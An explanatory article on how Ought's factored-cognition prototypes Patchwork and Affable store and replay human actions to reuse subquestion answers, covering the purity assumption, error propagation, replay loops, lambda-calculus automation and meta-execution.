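# Memoization and reuse of subquestion answers in factored cognition

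## Factored cognition and the problem of repeated subquestions

Factored cognition is a method of answering a hard question by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces and giving each piece to a worker who does not see the whole. The workers can be people or machine-learning models. Ought, a non-profit research lab, organised its early research around the method and released two prototypes for it in 2018. The lab wanted to train machine-learning systems on careful human thinking, so it needed that thinking in a form a computer could record. According to its project overview, *Factored Cognition*, the only concrete way the lab knew to get this was to have people deliberate through explicit actions, each taken with only a little information in view.

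The same small questions can recur in different parts of a large problem. Two people working on separate parts may both need the population of Canada, or the sum of the same two numbers, without knowing that the other has asked. A system that records earlier work can reuse it instead of asking a person again.

### A multiplication split between workers

The scheme in Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* starts from an imagined worker, H, a helpful person with a computer science degree, no other special knowledge and 15 minutes to work. She receives a task as a string of text at a terminal, types a string of text back and leaves for good, so nothing she has learned carries over unless she wrote it down. Ought simplified the problem in three ways: it set aside how to motivate workers, gave each of them only a short time, and treated them all as having the same background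 knowledge. In practice many people fill the role of H, and they differ. But the simplifications make organising human work much like programming, because an algorithm can call H many times, like a function.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the scheme with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" H does not multiply the numbers herself. She asks for 300 × 5019, then for 50 × 5019, and when both answers have come back she asks for their sum plus a last 5019. Each subquestion goes to a separate instance of H, who sees that subquestion and nothing of the larger problem. Any of these workers could split her own piece further. If none of them does, the finished work looks like this:

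| Question | Subquestions and their answers | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019: 1,505,700<br>50 × 5019: 250,950<br>1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019: 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |
| What is 300 × 5019? | none | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | none | 1,761,669 |

Each row is a workspace, which contains the text of one question, any notes, its subquestions and their answers. The four workspaces form a question tree, with the original question at the top and all levels of subquestions below it.

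If H's 15 minutes keep running while she waits for an answer, the whole tree below her has to finish within them. If the clock stops while she waits, she gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and change the worker, so that one person handles the workspace up to the first subquestion and another takes over when the answer arrives. Each worker sees a context, which is an unchangeable snapshot of the workspace at that moment, and responds with an action. In Ought's *Patchwork*, one of the 2018 prototypes, H can ask a subquestion, write a note, open a pointer or reply. The multiplication therefore takes seven actions: three subquestions and a reply in the top workspace, and one reply in each of the others.

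A pointer is a reference to data that a worker can pass on without reading it. Without pointers, all information has to fit into the text that one worker sends another, so a worker couldn't hand over a list of a million numbers for sorting. Ought marks the data with square brackets. If H asks "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 × #2?" with both pointers locked. She can use #1 in a subquestion of her own ("Is #1 equal to 1?") or unlock it to read the number. The set of unlocked pointers is part of the context, so a worker who has seen the 300 and a worker who has not are in different contexts even if everything else on the screen is the same.

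The last part of the scheme is a budget for each workspace, which limits the work it may use or pass on. When H asks a subquestion, she sets the maximum share of her budget it may use. When the answer returns, the system deducts the amount the subquestion actually used.

### Why the number of calls matters

Removing the limit on calls gives HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on indefinitely. HCH can't be built, but it serves as an ideal for real systems to approximate.

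Amplification gives a worker helpers so that the group can answer questions the worker alone could not. Because the group is slow, distillation then trains a fast model to reproduce its answers, and that model becomes the helper in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed alternating the two steps to train models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. If this succeeds, the final model approximates the answers of an "exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert.

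A team of that kind is expensive to staff. Ought's overview describes a thought experiment in which someone works for 15 minutes with 100 very fast assistants, each of whom has 100 assistants in turn. One level of helpers makes 101 workers, two levels make 10,101, and three make a little over a million. If the workers were real people and each spent the full 15 minutes, answering one question with three levels would take about 250,000 hours, or some 126 working years of 2,000 hours each. Ought was content to study such strategies on paper because it expected machine learning to take over H's labour eventually.

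Some of the work in factored cognition is repeated. How much depends on the problem, and the amount differs widely between two of the artificial tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in their experiments. In one, the goal is to find the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions. Some definitions give a number outright, and others apply a function to two earlier variables. To find a value, the procedure looks up the definition, evaluates the two variables in it and applies the function. Although there are only 64 values to find, a plain recursive procedure can evaluate the same variable five times if five later definitions use it, along with all the variables it depends on.

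The other task is to sum a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0xx1xx, where x stands for either digit. The procedure replaces the first x with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. Because the two halves never overlap, a pattern with four open places leads to 31 distinct questions, including the final lookups, and storing earlier results saves no work within a tree of any size. Storage helps only across trees. Six places with three possible symbols allow 729 patterns, so a system that answers many such questions soon encounters repeats. Christiano and colleagues report that direct recursion was inefficient for all five of their tasks, but the inefficiency evidently has more than one cause, and reuse can remove only the part that comes from repetition.

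Language models have made the workers much cheaper, but decomposition still adds time. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies systems in which a language model answers from documents that a search step has fetched. In its test on 250 queries, plain retrieval took 0.03 seconds per query, while retrieval with decomposition took 16.7 seconds. Most of the difference is the time a model needs to write the subqueries.

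### Storing actions and storing answers

Memoization means storing a function's output for each input and returning it when the same input recurs. For example, a post-office clerk who has worked out the price of sending a two-kilogram parcel to Norway might write it on a card and use the card for the next such parcel. This works because the price depends only on weight and destination. If it also varied with the day of the week, the price on the card could be wrong.

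Ought proposed memoizing H, the human who answers the questions. The system saves each of her responses with the input that prompted it, and checks for a saved response before calling her again. This relies on the purity assumption, that H always takes the same action in the same context. Ought put caching outside the main part of its taxonomy because it reduces the number of calls to H, which matters a lot to anyone paying for them, but doesn't extend what amplification could achieve in theory.

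A system might store single actions or finished answers to questions. In action replay, it repeats a stored action of H's when a context identical to the original appears. In answer reuse, it returns the stored answer to a question. Both produce cache hits, cases in which the system finds a stored item and uses it.

Suppose "What is 351 × 5019?" comes up again in another tree, in the same form as before. Under action replay, the system matches the opening context to the earlier one and repeats H's action, asking for 300 × 5019. The new workspace also matches an old one, so the system gives the old reply, and it continues this way through all seven actions. The system rebuilds the whole tree without human input. Under answer reuse, it returns 1,761,669 immediately.

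If the question changes to 352 × 5019, the opening context is new, so neither method applies to it and a person has to act. If she splits 352 the same way as before, two of her subquestions have already been answered, and either method supplies the answers, 1,505,700 and 250,950, without further human work.

Locked pointers can make memoized actions more general than memoized answers. When both numbers are hidden, every multiplication starts from the same context, "What is #1 × #2?" If H's first action is to ask whether #1 equals 1, she has taken it without knowing either number, so the system can repeat it for any pair. The product 1,761,669, by contrast, is wrong for nearly all other pairs. A table of actions can therefore hold a procedure that works on questions nobody has asked before. This generality lasts only while the pointers stay locked. After H unlocks #1 and sees 300, the system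 can reuse her subsequent actions only when #1 is 300.

Recent language-model systems use both forms, though not under these names. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggests a small table that maps a user's query to the list of subqueries a model wrote for it. This stores an action, so the system doesn't have to split the question again but still has to search for the answers. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps the answers themselves and reuses them across questions. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) sets up reuse within a single problem. It instructs the main model to send self-contained questions to sub-models that never see the global problem, and to keep the verified answers in a table for later turns.

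The last two systems both require a subquestion to make sense by itself, and reuse depends on this. For example, "When was she born?" has to become "When was Marie Curie born?" before it is useful as an entry in a shared table. Factored cognition has the same requirement in order to keep each worker's task small. This also makes matches more likely, because the less a context contains, the more often an identical one occurs.

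### What reuse might save and what it might spread

The arithmetic above suggests that no single percentage can describe how much human work reuse saves, because the saving depends on how often contexts or questions recur and whether they recur in exactly the same form.

Reusing stored answers can spread mistakes. Ought's taxonomy notes that one worker's mistake in the middle of a tree can spoil the final answer if those who use her result are not careful, and that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls. Suppose the worker on 50 × 5019 swaps two digits and replies 250,590. The top-level answer becomes 1,761,309, which is off by 360. Without reuse, the damage stays in that tree, and the next person to face 50 × 5019 will probably get it right. If the answer is reused, the error enters every later tree that needs the product, because no one works it out again. But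 reuse also means fewer fresh calls, and so fewer chances to make a mistake. One can't tell from the design which effect matters more.

The evidence comes from several kinds of work that overlap less than one would like. Patchwork and its successor Affable, which Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) introduced, store human actions and repeat them. Working prototypes like these can establish that a given procedure can be automated, but a demonstration chosen by its builders provides little evidence of how often ordinary questions would benefit. Calculations can cover trees far too large for anyone to run, but they require assumptions about repetition and error.

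Ought also ran experiments with people, using Mosaic, a web app for question trees, and Relay, an app in which participants take turns on one problem. Neither app supported automation. In its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought still planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation, but by December it had gone ahead without one. The participants therefore worked in different programs from the one that stored actions, and the experiments provide evidence about the effort and mistakes involved in factored work rather than about reuse itself. Measurements on language models cover systems with working caches and large numbers of questions. Those caches save computation and waiting time, but a further argument is needed to show that caching would save a human H's time.

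## How Patchwork records and replays human actions

Patchwork is a command-line Python program in which a person answers questions by splitting them into subquestions, while the program repeats her earlier actions wherever it can. Ben Weinstein-Raun built it for Ought in 2018. That July, Ought explained that the aim was to work out solid foundations for the next version of Mosaic, including automation and proper support for multiple users. Patchwork therefore keeps all its state in an explicit store, as a web app would have to.

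A session begins when the user types a question at a prompt. Patchwork then shows her one context after another. According to the README in Ought's repository, a context can have four parts: the question, a scratchpad for notes, the subquestions so far, and a pointer to the workspace's previous version. She can immediately read the question, the scratchpad and the text of the subquestions, but the answers and the workspaces that produced them start out locked. A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign with a label, so $a1 is the answer to the first subquestion and $w1 is the workspace behind it. An open pointer appears in square brackets with its content, as in [$1: 5019].

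For the four possible actions she types *ask*, *scratch* (which replaces the text of the scratchpad), *unlock* or *reply*.

### One question from start to finish

The multiplication 351 × 5019 took seven actions when H read each answer as it arrived. In Patchwork the answers arrive locked, and she can, without reading the two products, pass them to whoever does the addition. The table shows one way to do the work, with the steps in the order they become necessary.

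| Step | Workspace | What H sees | What H types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 × 5019 | the question | ask What is 300 × 5019? |
| 2 | 351 × 5019 | the question and one subquestion, with $a1 locked | ask What is 50 × 5019? |
| 3 | 351 × 5019 | the question and two subquestions, with $a1 and $a2 locked | ask What is $a1 + $a2 + 5019? |
| 4 | 351 × 5019 | the question and three subquestions, with all answers locked | unlock $a3 |
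| 5 | the sum | What is $1 + $2 + 5019? | unlock $1 |
| 6 | 300 × 5019 | the question | reply 1505700 |
| 7 | the sum | What is [$1: 1505700] + $2 + 5019? | unlock $2 |
| 8 | 50 × 5019 | the question | reply 250950 |
| 9 | the sum | What is [$1: 1505700] + [$2: 250950] + 5019? | reply 1761669 |
| 10 | 351 × 5019 | as in step 4, but with $a3 open | reply 1761669 |

The three extra actions are all unlocks.

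A typed command takes effect only when a part of the program called the scheduler executes it. The scheduler decides when to execute each action and which context to show to which user. When it executes step 1, it adds the subquestion to the datastore and creates two new contexts. One is the next view of the top workspace, which now lists the subquestion, and the other is the opening view of a new workspace for "What is 300 × 5019?". The scheduler also stores the context H saw together with the action she took.

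If an identical context comes up later, the scheduler repeats the stored action without showing the context to a person. That action may create further contexts, some of which also match stored ones, so many steps can run between two human actions.

If another worker wants to add 5019 to two different hidden numbers, Patchwork can replay only step 5, because H took that step before either number was visible. This saves H the easiest of the three actions.

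### Why an answer can travel unread

When H types step 3, neither product exists yet. The pointers $a1 and $a2 are promises, a programming term for references to data that will arrive later. H can put a promise into a question like any other pointer, and she needs the data only when she unlocks it. Step 4 therefore pauses the top workspace until the sum is ready, and step 5 pauses the sum until someone has worked out 300 × 5019. This is lazy evaluation, in which a system puts off work until something needs the result. In Ought's illustration, H asks three questions in a row, each using the answer to the one before, and has to wait only when she opens the third answer.

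Laziness can save human work even without replay. Ought's taxonomy suggests doing a subtask only when the final answer requires it, and only in as much detail as the answer requires. If H asks for a check by a second method and then replies without opening the result, a fully lazy system never has to send the check to anyone.

Laziness also helps replay, since contexts look alike while their pointers stay locked. Nothing H sees in steps 1 to 4 depends on the value of either product, so Patchwork can replay these steps no matter what the other workspaces return. If it displayed answers as they came in, the context at step 3 would contain 1,505,700 and 250,950, and changing one digit would create a new context that needed a person. The drawback is that Patchwork also replays these steps when a product is wrong. A person who read 250,590 at step 3 might have noticed the swapped digits, but nobody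 reads the number until step 9.

### When two contexts count as the same

Patchwork compares text that may contain pointers, which Ought calls "hypertext" by analogy with web pages and their links. Two pieces of hypertext are equal if they print as the same string after the program puts every address in them into a standard form.

The datastore makes this last step necessary. It is content-addressed, so it identifies each item by its content and keeps only one copy. If two workers write "250950", the second gets back the address of the first worker's entry. This deduplication is simple for data that already exists, but the datastore has to assign an address to a promise before there is any content to compare.

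Suppose that "250950" is already stored at address 41 as the answer to "What is 25 × 10,038?". H now asks for 50 × 5019, and the datastore reserves address 97 for the answer. When the answer arrives, it duplicates the entry at 41. Other workspaces may already contain address 97, so the datastore can't just remove it. Instead, it records 97 as an alias of 41 and redirects references to 97 there. The program replaces 97 with 41 in later comparisons, so two texts that reach the same number by different routes count as equal.

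The README states this rule for hypertext, but contexts seem to need a looser one. If a match depended on the addresses of locked data, "What is $1 + $2 + 5019?" would match an earlier context only when the hidden numbers were the same. But under Ought's taxonomy, a system should reuse H's action whatever value a locked pointer hides. Patchwork therefore presumably compares the labels on the screen, $1 and $2, which stay the same whatever they hide, and treats two contexts as identical if they look the same to H.

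The test compares text and ignores meaning, so "What is 50 × 5019?" and "What is 5019 × 50?" are different contexts. Two workspaces are also different if their scratchpads differ by a comma, or if H asked the same subquestions in a different order. This strictness reduces cache hits, but it ensures that the program only repeats an action that somebody once took when shown the same text.

A person has to act in every context that has no match. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical system that builds on the taxonomy, calls caching an easy way to reduce human labour once a system has pointers, but adds that caching alone can never fully automate responses in new contexts. That would require meta-execution, in which the system asks a group of workers "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of showing H the context directly. The whole context is hidden behind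 the pointer, and the workers take it apart by splitting a question into its first word and the rest, and a word into its first letter and the rest. Even if the question is new, all its parts may be familiar, and stored actions can deal with familiar parts.

Patchwork does not include meta-execution. Ought expected that each ordinary action would require a lot of work at the higher level for a long time, and recommended getting the basic system running first. In its proposal, Ought also favoured letting workers edit a workspace freely, but recognised that free-form edits are harder to automate. Patchwork leaves out editing, so the scheduler always has a fixed text to compare.

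### The purity assumption

Replay depends on the purity assumption, named after pure functions in programming, whose output depends only on their input. For H to be pure, any two workers would have to act the same way in the same context, each worker would have to do so every time, and no change outside the context could affect what she ought to do.

People don't always act the same way in the same context, but once the table of stored actions contains an action for a context, it always returns that action. If the assumption that people are consistent is false, Patchwork therefore gives no error message. It replays an action that the person at the keyboard would not have taken, and she never finds out because she isn't shown the context. A successful run is thus no evidence that the assumption holds. Testing it would require showing people contexts that already have a stored action and comparing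 their responses, but Patchwork is designed to skip those contexts.

Ought acknowledged that workers differ, and it found this in its experiments. In December 2018, it reported that participants in Relay differed widely in their skill at programming puzzles. Participants in Mosaic had not settled on common norms, such as whether to use up a time budget or return what was left. In a later experiment, Ought showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps, and participants "disagreed a lot" about which steps were valid. None of these experiments involved replay, but the last comes close to the relevant test, because people judged small pieces with little other context and still disagreed.

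When workers differ, replay reuses the action of whoever sees a context first each time that context recurs. Later trees benefit if that person is the best at arithmetic, but if she is the worst, they all get her answer and a more skilled colleague never has the chance to give a better one. Replay does bring some consistency, since the replayed parts of every tree follow one worker's norms, but which worker's norms they follow depends on who arrived first.

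A single worker's responses also vary. She gets tired, misreads a question or hits the wrong key, and Patchwork then replays the mistake whenever the same context recurs. Variation is sometimes useful. Someone who doubts an answer might ask the same question three times and compare the replies. Patchwork would return three copies of the first reply, so their agreement would add no evidence that the answer is right. She would have to change the wording to get a fresh opinion.

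A worker's memory can cause more problems than her mistakes. Ought pointed out that nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later. Its solution was to use different people for successive messages and rely on the workspace to give them "roughly comparable mental states". This condition is weaker than purity, but a single person at a terminal still doesn't meet it, because she may answer a question she has just asked.

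Suppose she asks "What is [300] × [5019]?" and Patchwork next shows her "What is $1 × $2?" with both pointers locked. She remembers the numbers and replies 1505700 without opening either pointer. If the scheduler matches contexts by the labels on the screen, it stores that reply for a context with no numbers in it and will return 1505700 for every product requested in this form, including 7 × 8. The two contexts are identical, but this is still a false hit, meaning that the stored item does not fit the new question. A careful user would open the pointers first, but the program cannot detect whether an action relies on what is on the screen or on what the user remembers.

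Third, the assumption can fail because the world changes. The answer to "What is the population of Canada?" differs from one year to the next, though the context stays the same. Ought thought that a system could treat a search on Google or Wikipedia as a pure function if the information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem. That standard is too lenient if the system keeps replies after the problem is solved. A user can start Patchwork with a database file, and in the web version that Ought had in mind, the database would hold the contents of the datastore and the scheduler. A stored reply could then reappear long after the problem that prompted it. Whether it is still accurate would depend on how much the information had changed since someone stored it, however quickly the new problem is solved.

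The remedy is to make the change visible in the context. For example, the answer to "What was the population of Canada in July 2018?" stays the same because the question includes the date. A conversation is harder because every message changes the situation. Ought proposed rerunning the whole computation after each message, asking what to send next given a transcript of the dialogue so far, with the transcript behind a pointer. Patchwork could then replay any step that doesn't open the transcript, because its context is unchanged. Opening the transcript creates a new context, which a person handles. Ought also considered a pointer to the outside world that can't be copied and can be used to send only one message, which would stop two workers from interfering with each other's conversations.

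### Loops, failed answers and other defects

Patchwork shows that recording, matching and replaying actions can work together in an ordinary program. The repository includes a screen recording in which Patchwork automates part of checking whether a list is sorted. As of July 2018, it was still unknown how often contexts recur in ordinary use, because Ought had run only informal experiments with single users in Mosaic. The README warns of bugs and expresses doubt that the program's abstractions are powerful enough for a complete HCH system.

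One listed problem is that replay can run forever. Suppose H sees "What is 300 × 5019?", prefers the reverse order and asks "What is 5019 × 300?". Another worker sees this, has the opposite preference and asks "What is 300 × 5019?". This opens a workspace whose first context matches the original, so the scheduler repeats the first worker's action, then the second's, and keeps opening workspaces without human involvement. With people alone, the loop would probably have ended quickly because someone would eventually have done the multiplication, but replay repeats the same actions every time.

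Ought put an explicit check against such loops into Patchwork. A repeated context is not enough to identify a loop. For example, a worker can find the length of a list by asking for the length of the list without its first item. If the list is behind a locked pointer, each question opens with the same context, but this repetition is harmless because the list gets shorter each time. Ought notes that a system with recursion and pointers can carry out any computation that a computer can. No test can tell in every case whether a run of such a system will end.

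Budgets would remove the need for a check, because if each subquestion received strictly less than its parent, every chain of questions would eventually end. Some long calculations would stop before finishing, though. Patchwork has no budgets, and adding them would reduce cache hits, because otherwise identical contexts that showed different budgets would no longer match.

Laziness lets a worker pass on an answer that doesn't exist yet and may never exist, for instance because the question was malformed. Patchwork has no way to mark an answer as failed, so the next worker might open a pointer and see "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?". While the pointer is locked, neither people nor the scheduler can distinguish the failure from a number. Replay can also make a failure permanent. If a worker gives up on a question that was too hard for her, the program stores her reply, and a better-informed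 colleague never sees the question.

Ought sketched a fix in which each subquestion has two possible continuations, one for success and one for failure. The system would create only the likelier one and let work proceed. If the guess proved wrong, it would go back, create the other and discard whatever depended on the wrong guess. Computer processors handle branches in a program in much the same way, which is called speculative execution. The system could also guess the form of ordinary answers. If replies to some kind of question usually take the form "The answer is #1", it could assume that form before the reply exists. The real reply would later show whether the guess was right, but Patchwork doesn't check a replayed action against what a person would do now. Speculative execution was still among Ought's plans at the end of 2018.

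Workers also have only a partial view of how an answer came about. They can open the workspace behind it and follow links to earlier versions to see what previous workers asked and wrote, but not which pointers those workers unlocked. The scheduler stores the set of open pointers as part of every context, but Ought had not made the history of contexts available to workers. A worker who inspects the answer 1505700 to "What is $1 × $2?" therefore can't find out whether its author ever looked at the numbers. Patchwork also has no convenient way to revise a question after asking it.

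Support for several users was one of the reasons for building Patchwork, but it remained rudimentary. Ought described the code for user sessions as "hacky" and left open what should happen if someone asks a root question that another user is already working on. The same problem affects replay in any workspace. If two people receive identical contexts before either has acted, the program has no action to replay and may end up with two different actions for one context. The purity assumption rules this out by definition, so it gives no rule for choosing between them. By the end of the year, Ought had moved its work on automation to Patchwork's successor, Affable.

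## Demonstrations of procedures learned from a few answers

If H takes an action while a pointer is still locked, a system can repeat that action whatever data the pointer refers to. Her first action on "What is the length of list #1?" therefore works for both a shopping list and a telephone directory.

### The length of a list

Ought's taxonomy uses this question to show how a few stored actions can form a complete procedure. To find a list's length, H first asks whether the list is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If not, she asks for the list without its first element (the remainder), then asks for the remainder's length and adds one. The table gives every context that can arise and how often each occurs for a list of 1,000 elements.

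| Answers H has received so far | What H does | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| none | asks "Is #1 empty?" | 1,001 |
| not empty | asks "What is the remainder of list #1?" | 1,000 |
| not empty; the remainder is #2 | asks "What is the length of list #2?" | 1,000 |
| the same, and the length of #2 is #3 | asks "What is 1 + #3?" | 1,000 |
| the same, and the sum is #4 | replies #4 | 1,000 |
| empty | replies 0 | 1 |

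A workspace with a non-empty list takes five actions, and one with an empty list takes two. A list of n elements leads to n workspaces with non-empty lists and a last one with an empty list, so people working without replay take 5n + 2 actions, or 5,002 for 1,000 elements. With replay they take six, because both kinds of workspace start with the same context and the system can repeat every action after its first occurrence. A one-element list produces all six contexts, so H could teach the system on that list and never see the 1,000-element one.

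The count of six actions depends on which values the screen hides. Ought's example shows "Yes" and "No" as plain text, but the count is six only if every length, including the final 0, is returned behind a pointer. If lengths appeared as plain numbers, the fourth and fifth rows would look different for each remainder, and people would have to take 2,004 actions. If the list were visible as well, every remainder would be a new question, and replay would save no work on a first run. Ought suggested that a later system might learn when to hide values.

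### Subquestions that open the data

Neither count includes the work of answering the basic subquestions: whether a list is empty, what its remainder is, and what one plus a number is. Someone has to open a pointer to answer these, and the saving then depends on what the pointer contains.

Ought's README for Patchwork represents a list of four letters as [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]], in which each pair of brackets holds one element and the rest of the list. Opening a non-empty list shows the person answering only two more locked pointers, which look the same whatever the elements are. Three stored actions are enough to answer "Is #1 empty?": open the list, reply "No" if it contains something, and reply "Yes" if it doesn't. Finding the rest of the list takes two, one to open the list and one to reply with its second pointer.

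Addition is harder to reuse. When H opens the number in "What is 1 + #1?", she finds 0 the first time, then 1, and so on up to 999. Each number creates a new context that needs its own reply, so addition takes 1,001 actions, including the one for opening the pointer. With replay, a list of 1,000 elements takes 6 + 3 + 2 + 1,001 = 1,012 human actions in total. Without replay it takes 11,004, if every basic subquestion takes one opening and one reply. Replay still saves most of the work, but H now has to give another reply for each additional element.

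One remedy is to break numbers into parts too. In a talk in May 2018, Ought noted that arithmetic on very large numbers would require nested pointers instead of plain text. A number could be stored as a chain of digits starting with the last. To add one, H opens the last digit. If it is between 0 and 8, she replaces it with the digit one higher, and if it is 9, she writes 0 and asks for one plus the remaining digits. Fourteen stored actions cover every whole number this way, and the total for finding the length of a list falls to 25, however long the list is. A practical system would more likely let the computer do the addition.

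The basic subquestions need separate treatment for this reason. The six actions record a procedure, and their number is fixed. The number of actions the basic subquestions take depends on how the system represents the data and what the machine can already do. In Patchwork, even the six actions become seven, because all answers start locked and H also has to unlock the "Yes" or "No".

Patchwork's screen recording demonstrates replay on a related question, whether a list is sorted. H could answer it by comparing the first two elements and then asking whether the rest of the list is sorted. The steps for moving along the list are the same for any list, but whoever makes a comparison has to see both elements. A person would eventually have compared every pair of single lower-case letters, since there are only 676, but there would always be new pairs of surnames.

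Even the operation can be hidden from H. In the talk, Ought described applying a function to every element of a list, where the function is a message in ordinary language behind a pointer. H would take the same actions to work through the list whether the function was "translate into French" or "double", and she would not need to know which it was, though someone would still have to do the translating.

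### Affable and the lambda calculus

A list procedure handles one task, so it can't establish that stored actions could automate any computation. Derek Elkins, who joined Ought in November 2018, set out to verify this with Affable, the successor to Patchwork that he wrote in the programming language Haskell. According to Ought's *Foundations*, Affable is in effect an interpreter for a simple programming language, and people supply the code piece by piece as a run needs it. It can export the stored actions as reasonably readable Haskell. The six actions for the length of a list, for instance, amount to this line:

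`length list = if isEmpty list then 0 else 1 + length (remainder list)`

Elkins used human answers to teach Affable to evaluate the lambda calculus, a very small programming language in which every value is a function. According to course notes from the University of Maryland, a term in the language is a variable such as x, a function such as λx.x (which returns its input unchanged), or the application of one term to another. These are enough to express anything a computer can compute. Numbers, for example, become functions called Church numerals, and the numeral 3 applies another function three times.

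The CEK machine evaluates such terms in small steps. It is named for the three parts of its state. The control is the expression it is working on, the environment records the values of variables, and the continuation (the K) lists what remains to be done. The computer scientist Matt Might describes its operation with four rules. If the expression is an application, the machine evaluates the function first. Once the function is ready, it evaluates the argument, and once the argument is ready, it applies the function to it. If the expression is a variable, the machine looks it up in the environment.

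The first of Elkins's two examples was (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies the identity function (one that returns its input) to itself. Evaluating it takes four steps and uses each rule once.

| Expression | Known variables | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| (λx.x)(λy.y) | none | nothing |
| λx.x | none | evaluate the argument λy.y |
| λy.y | none | apply λx.x to the result |
| x | x is λy.y | nothing |
| λy.y | none | nothing |

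The second example was (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which takes two functions and returns the first. It takes seven steps by the same rules, but at the end the machine has to find x when the most recent entry in the environment is y. In Might's version, the search starts with the newest entry and moves to an older one if the names differ. In the first example the only entry was the right one, so Elkins probably needed a second term to cover the case in which a comparison fails.

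Elkins asked Affable "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for each of the two terms. Ought reports that this was enough to "completely automate the evaluation of all future lambda terms", including exponentiation with Church numerals and infinite loops. This is plausible because the expression is behind a pointer, so the opening context is the same for every term, and each rule depends only on whether the expression is a variable, a function or an application. A term like (λx.x x)(λx.x x), which reproduces itself at every step, then correctly runs forever without human involvement.

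Testing can't establish a claim about all terms, because there is always another term to try. Elkins instead looked at the stored actions formatted as code. With so few cases, a reader can compare each with the definition of the CEK machine and see whether any is missing or wrong. This is better evidence than a set of successful runs, but it isn't a formal proof, and Elkins had built the system. Ought also didn't explain how Affable took expressions apart or compared variable names. If H had to compare two names, each new pair would need a person, just as each new sum did in the list example. The claim about all future terms therefore holds only if the software compared the names or H's stored actions broke them into smaller pieces.

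*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) combined recursion with verification before *Foundations* did. It trained a neural network to carry out programs, changed the training examples so that the programs called themselves, and gave provable guarantees about the learned behaviour. A procedure that calls itself on a smaller problem can reduce inputs of any size to a limited number of cases. This also makes Affable's exported code short enough to check by eye.

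### Meta-execution

Affable could apply what it had learned to every new term because the wording around the term never changed. Ordinary questions vary in wording, so a system that has learned to answer "What is the length of list #1?" still has to ask a person to answer "How long is #1?".

Under meta-execution, workers who each see only a fragment of this new context would work out what H should do in it. Their final reply is an action, such as asking for the length of the list, which the system carries out in the original workspace. The system also stores the workers' own actions as usual.

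Caching alone can never fully automate new contexts, as Ought claims, because people can always type a question that nobody has typed before. But in meta-execution, a worker might see "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5", which is the same context for every word. If all contexts come in pieces like this, a finite table could in principle cover them all. Affable's result is consistent with Ought's claim because a new lambda term behind a pointer leaves the visible context unchanged. In a way, Elkins had applied the same idea to a language with three kinds of term.

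English is much less regular, and knowing that a finite table is possible is far from having one. In its May 2018 talk, Ought left open whether a lookup table could map contexts to human actions, or whether the mapping would involve so many separate subjects that only sophisticated machine learning could imitate it.

Getting started would also take a lot of work. H can read "What is 50 × 5019?" at a glance, but it contains five words or symbols separated by spaces, and 14 characters. If workers open each word, each position within a word and each character separately, reading the question takes 33 actions. Somebody then has to recognise a multiplication and decide how to split it. Replay would soon handle most of the reading, because the same letters recur, but the decisions would take longer to accumulate. Ought did not estimate how much work this would take. It wanted the basic system to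 work first because meta-execution runs on that system. It also thought little would be lost by waiting, since a working system could adopt meta-execution later.

### From lists to open-ended questions

The demonstrations are good evidence that people can automate an explicit algorithm with a handful of actions. But in all of them, the next step depends on a few simple facts about the data, such as whether a list is empty. H can ask for those facts and leave everything else hidden.

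Another example in Ought's taxonomy is "Summarize the book #1". H's first action is to open the pointer, and a system could repeat that for any book. She then reads "Who is John Galt?" and opens the next passage. Her context now contains text from a particular novel, so her stored actions from this point on can't be reused for a different book. She could summarise each chapter separately and combine the results, and that procedure would be reusable, but she would still have to read each new book.

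Numerical estimates are a simpler example of the difficulty. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes an example of estimating the number of cells in an adult frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis* by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. If H chose this method after seeing only "How many #1 are in #2?", the system would also estimate the number of people in Canada by dividing the volume of the country by the volume of a person. A careful H would first look at what the pointers contain, but then her choice would apply only to cells in that frog. Or she could ask "Do #1 fill #2 completely?" and divide the volumes only if the answer is yes. This keeps both pointers locked and makes the method reusable, but she has to know in advance which property matters, and finding that out is often most of the work of answering an open-ended question.

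Ought tried to have a language model learn such decompositions from human examples. Its system, based on GPT-2, matched the human steps 15% of the time on held-out questions. Ought considered this weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. The low rate may be due as much to the limits of a 2019 model as to the variety of the questions.

Ought had recognised the underlying problem before Affable existed. In the May 2018 talk, it argued that because question trees with pointers can run any program, a failure to solve some problem would mean that people couldn't find the necessary program through a series of short tasks, not that the framework couldn't run it. Ought expected particular trouble with problems halfway through a mathematics textbook, which readers solve with concepts built up over many earlier exercises. Affable's experiment doesn't address this difficulty, because whoever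 submits a lambda term has already written the program.

Some later systems have language models write the reusable program. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) describes a "functional cache", in which one model writes functions, another applies them, and a third checks whether a suitable function exists for each incoming task. For logic puzzles, the model applying the reusable function must first translate each puzzle into a list of conditions. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) stores a program that can produce responses to prompts with the same structure, so the cache can return an answer it has never stored. *CPU-ARC* (2026) turns each logical step of a model's reasoning into a Python function and calls the model for elementary language tasks, such as classifying or summarising a text. Those calls have much the same role as the basic subquestions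 in the list example.

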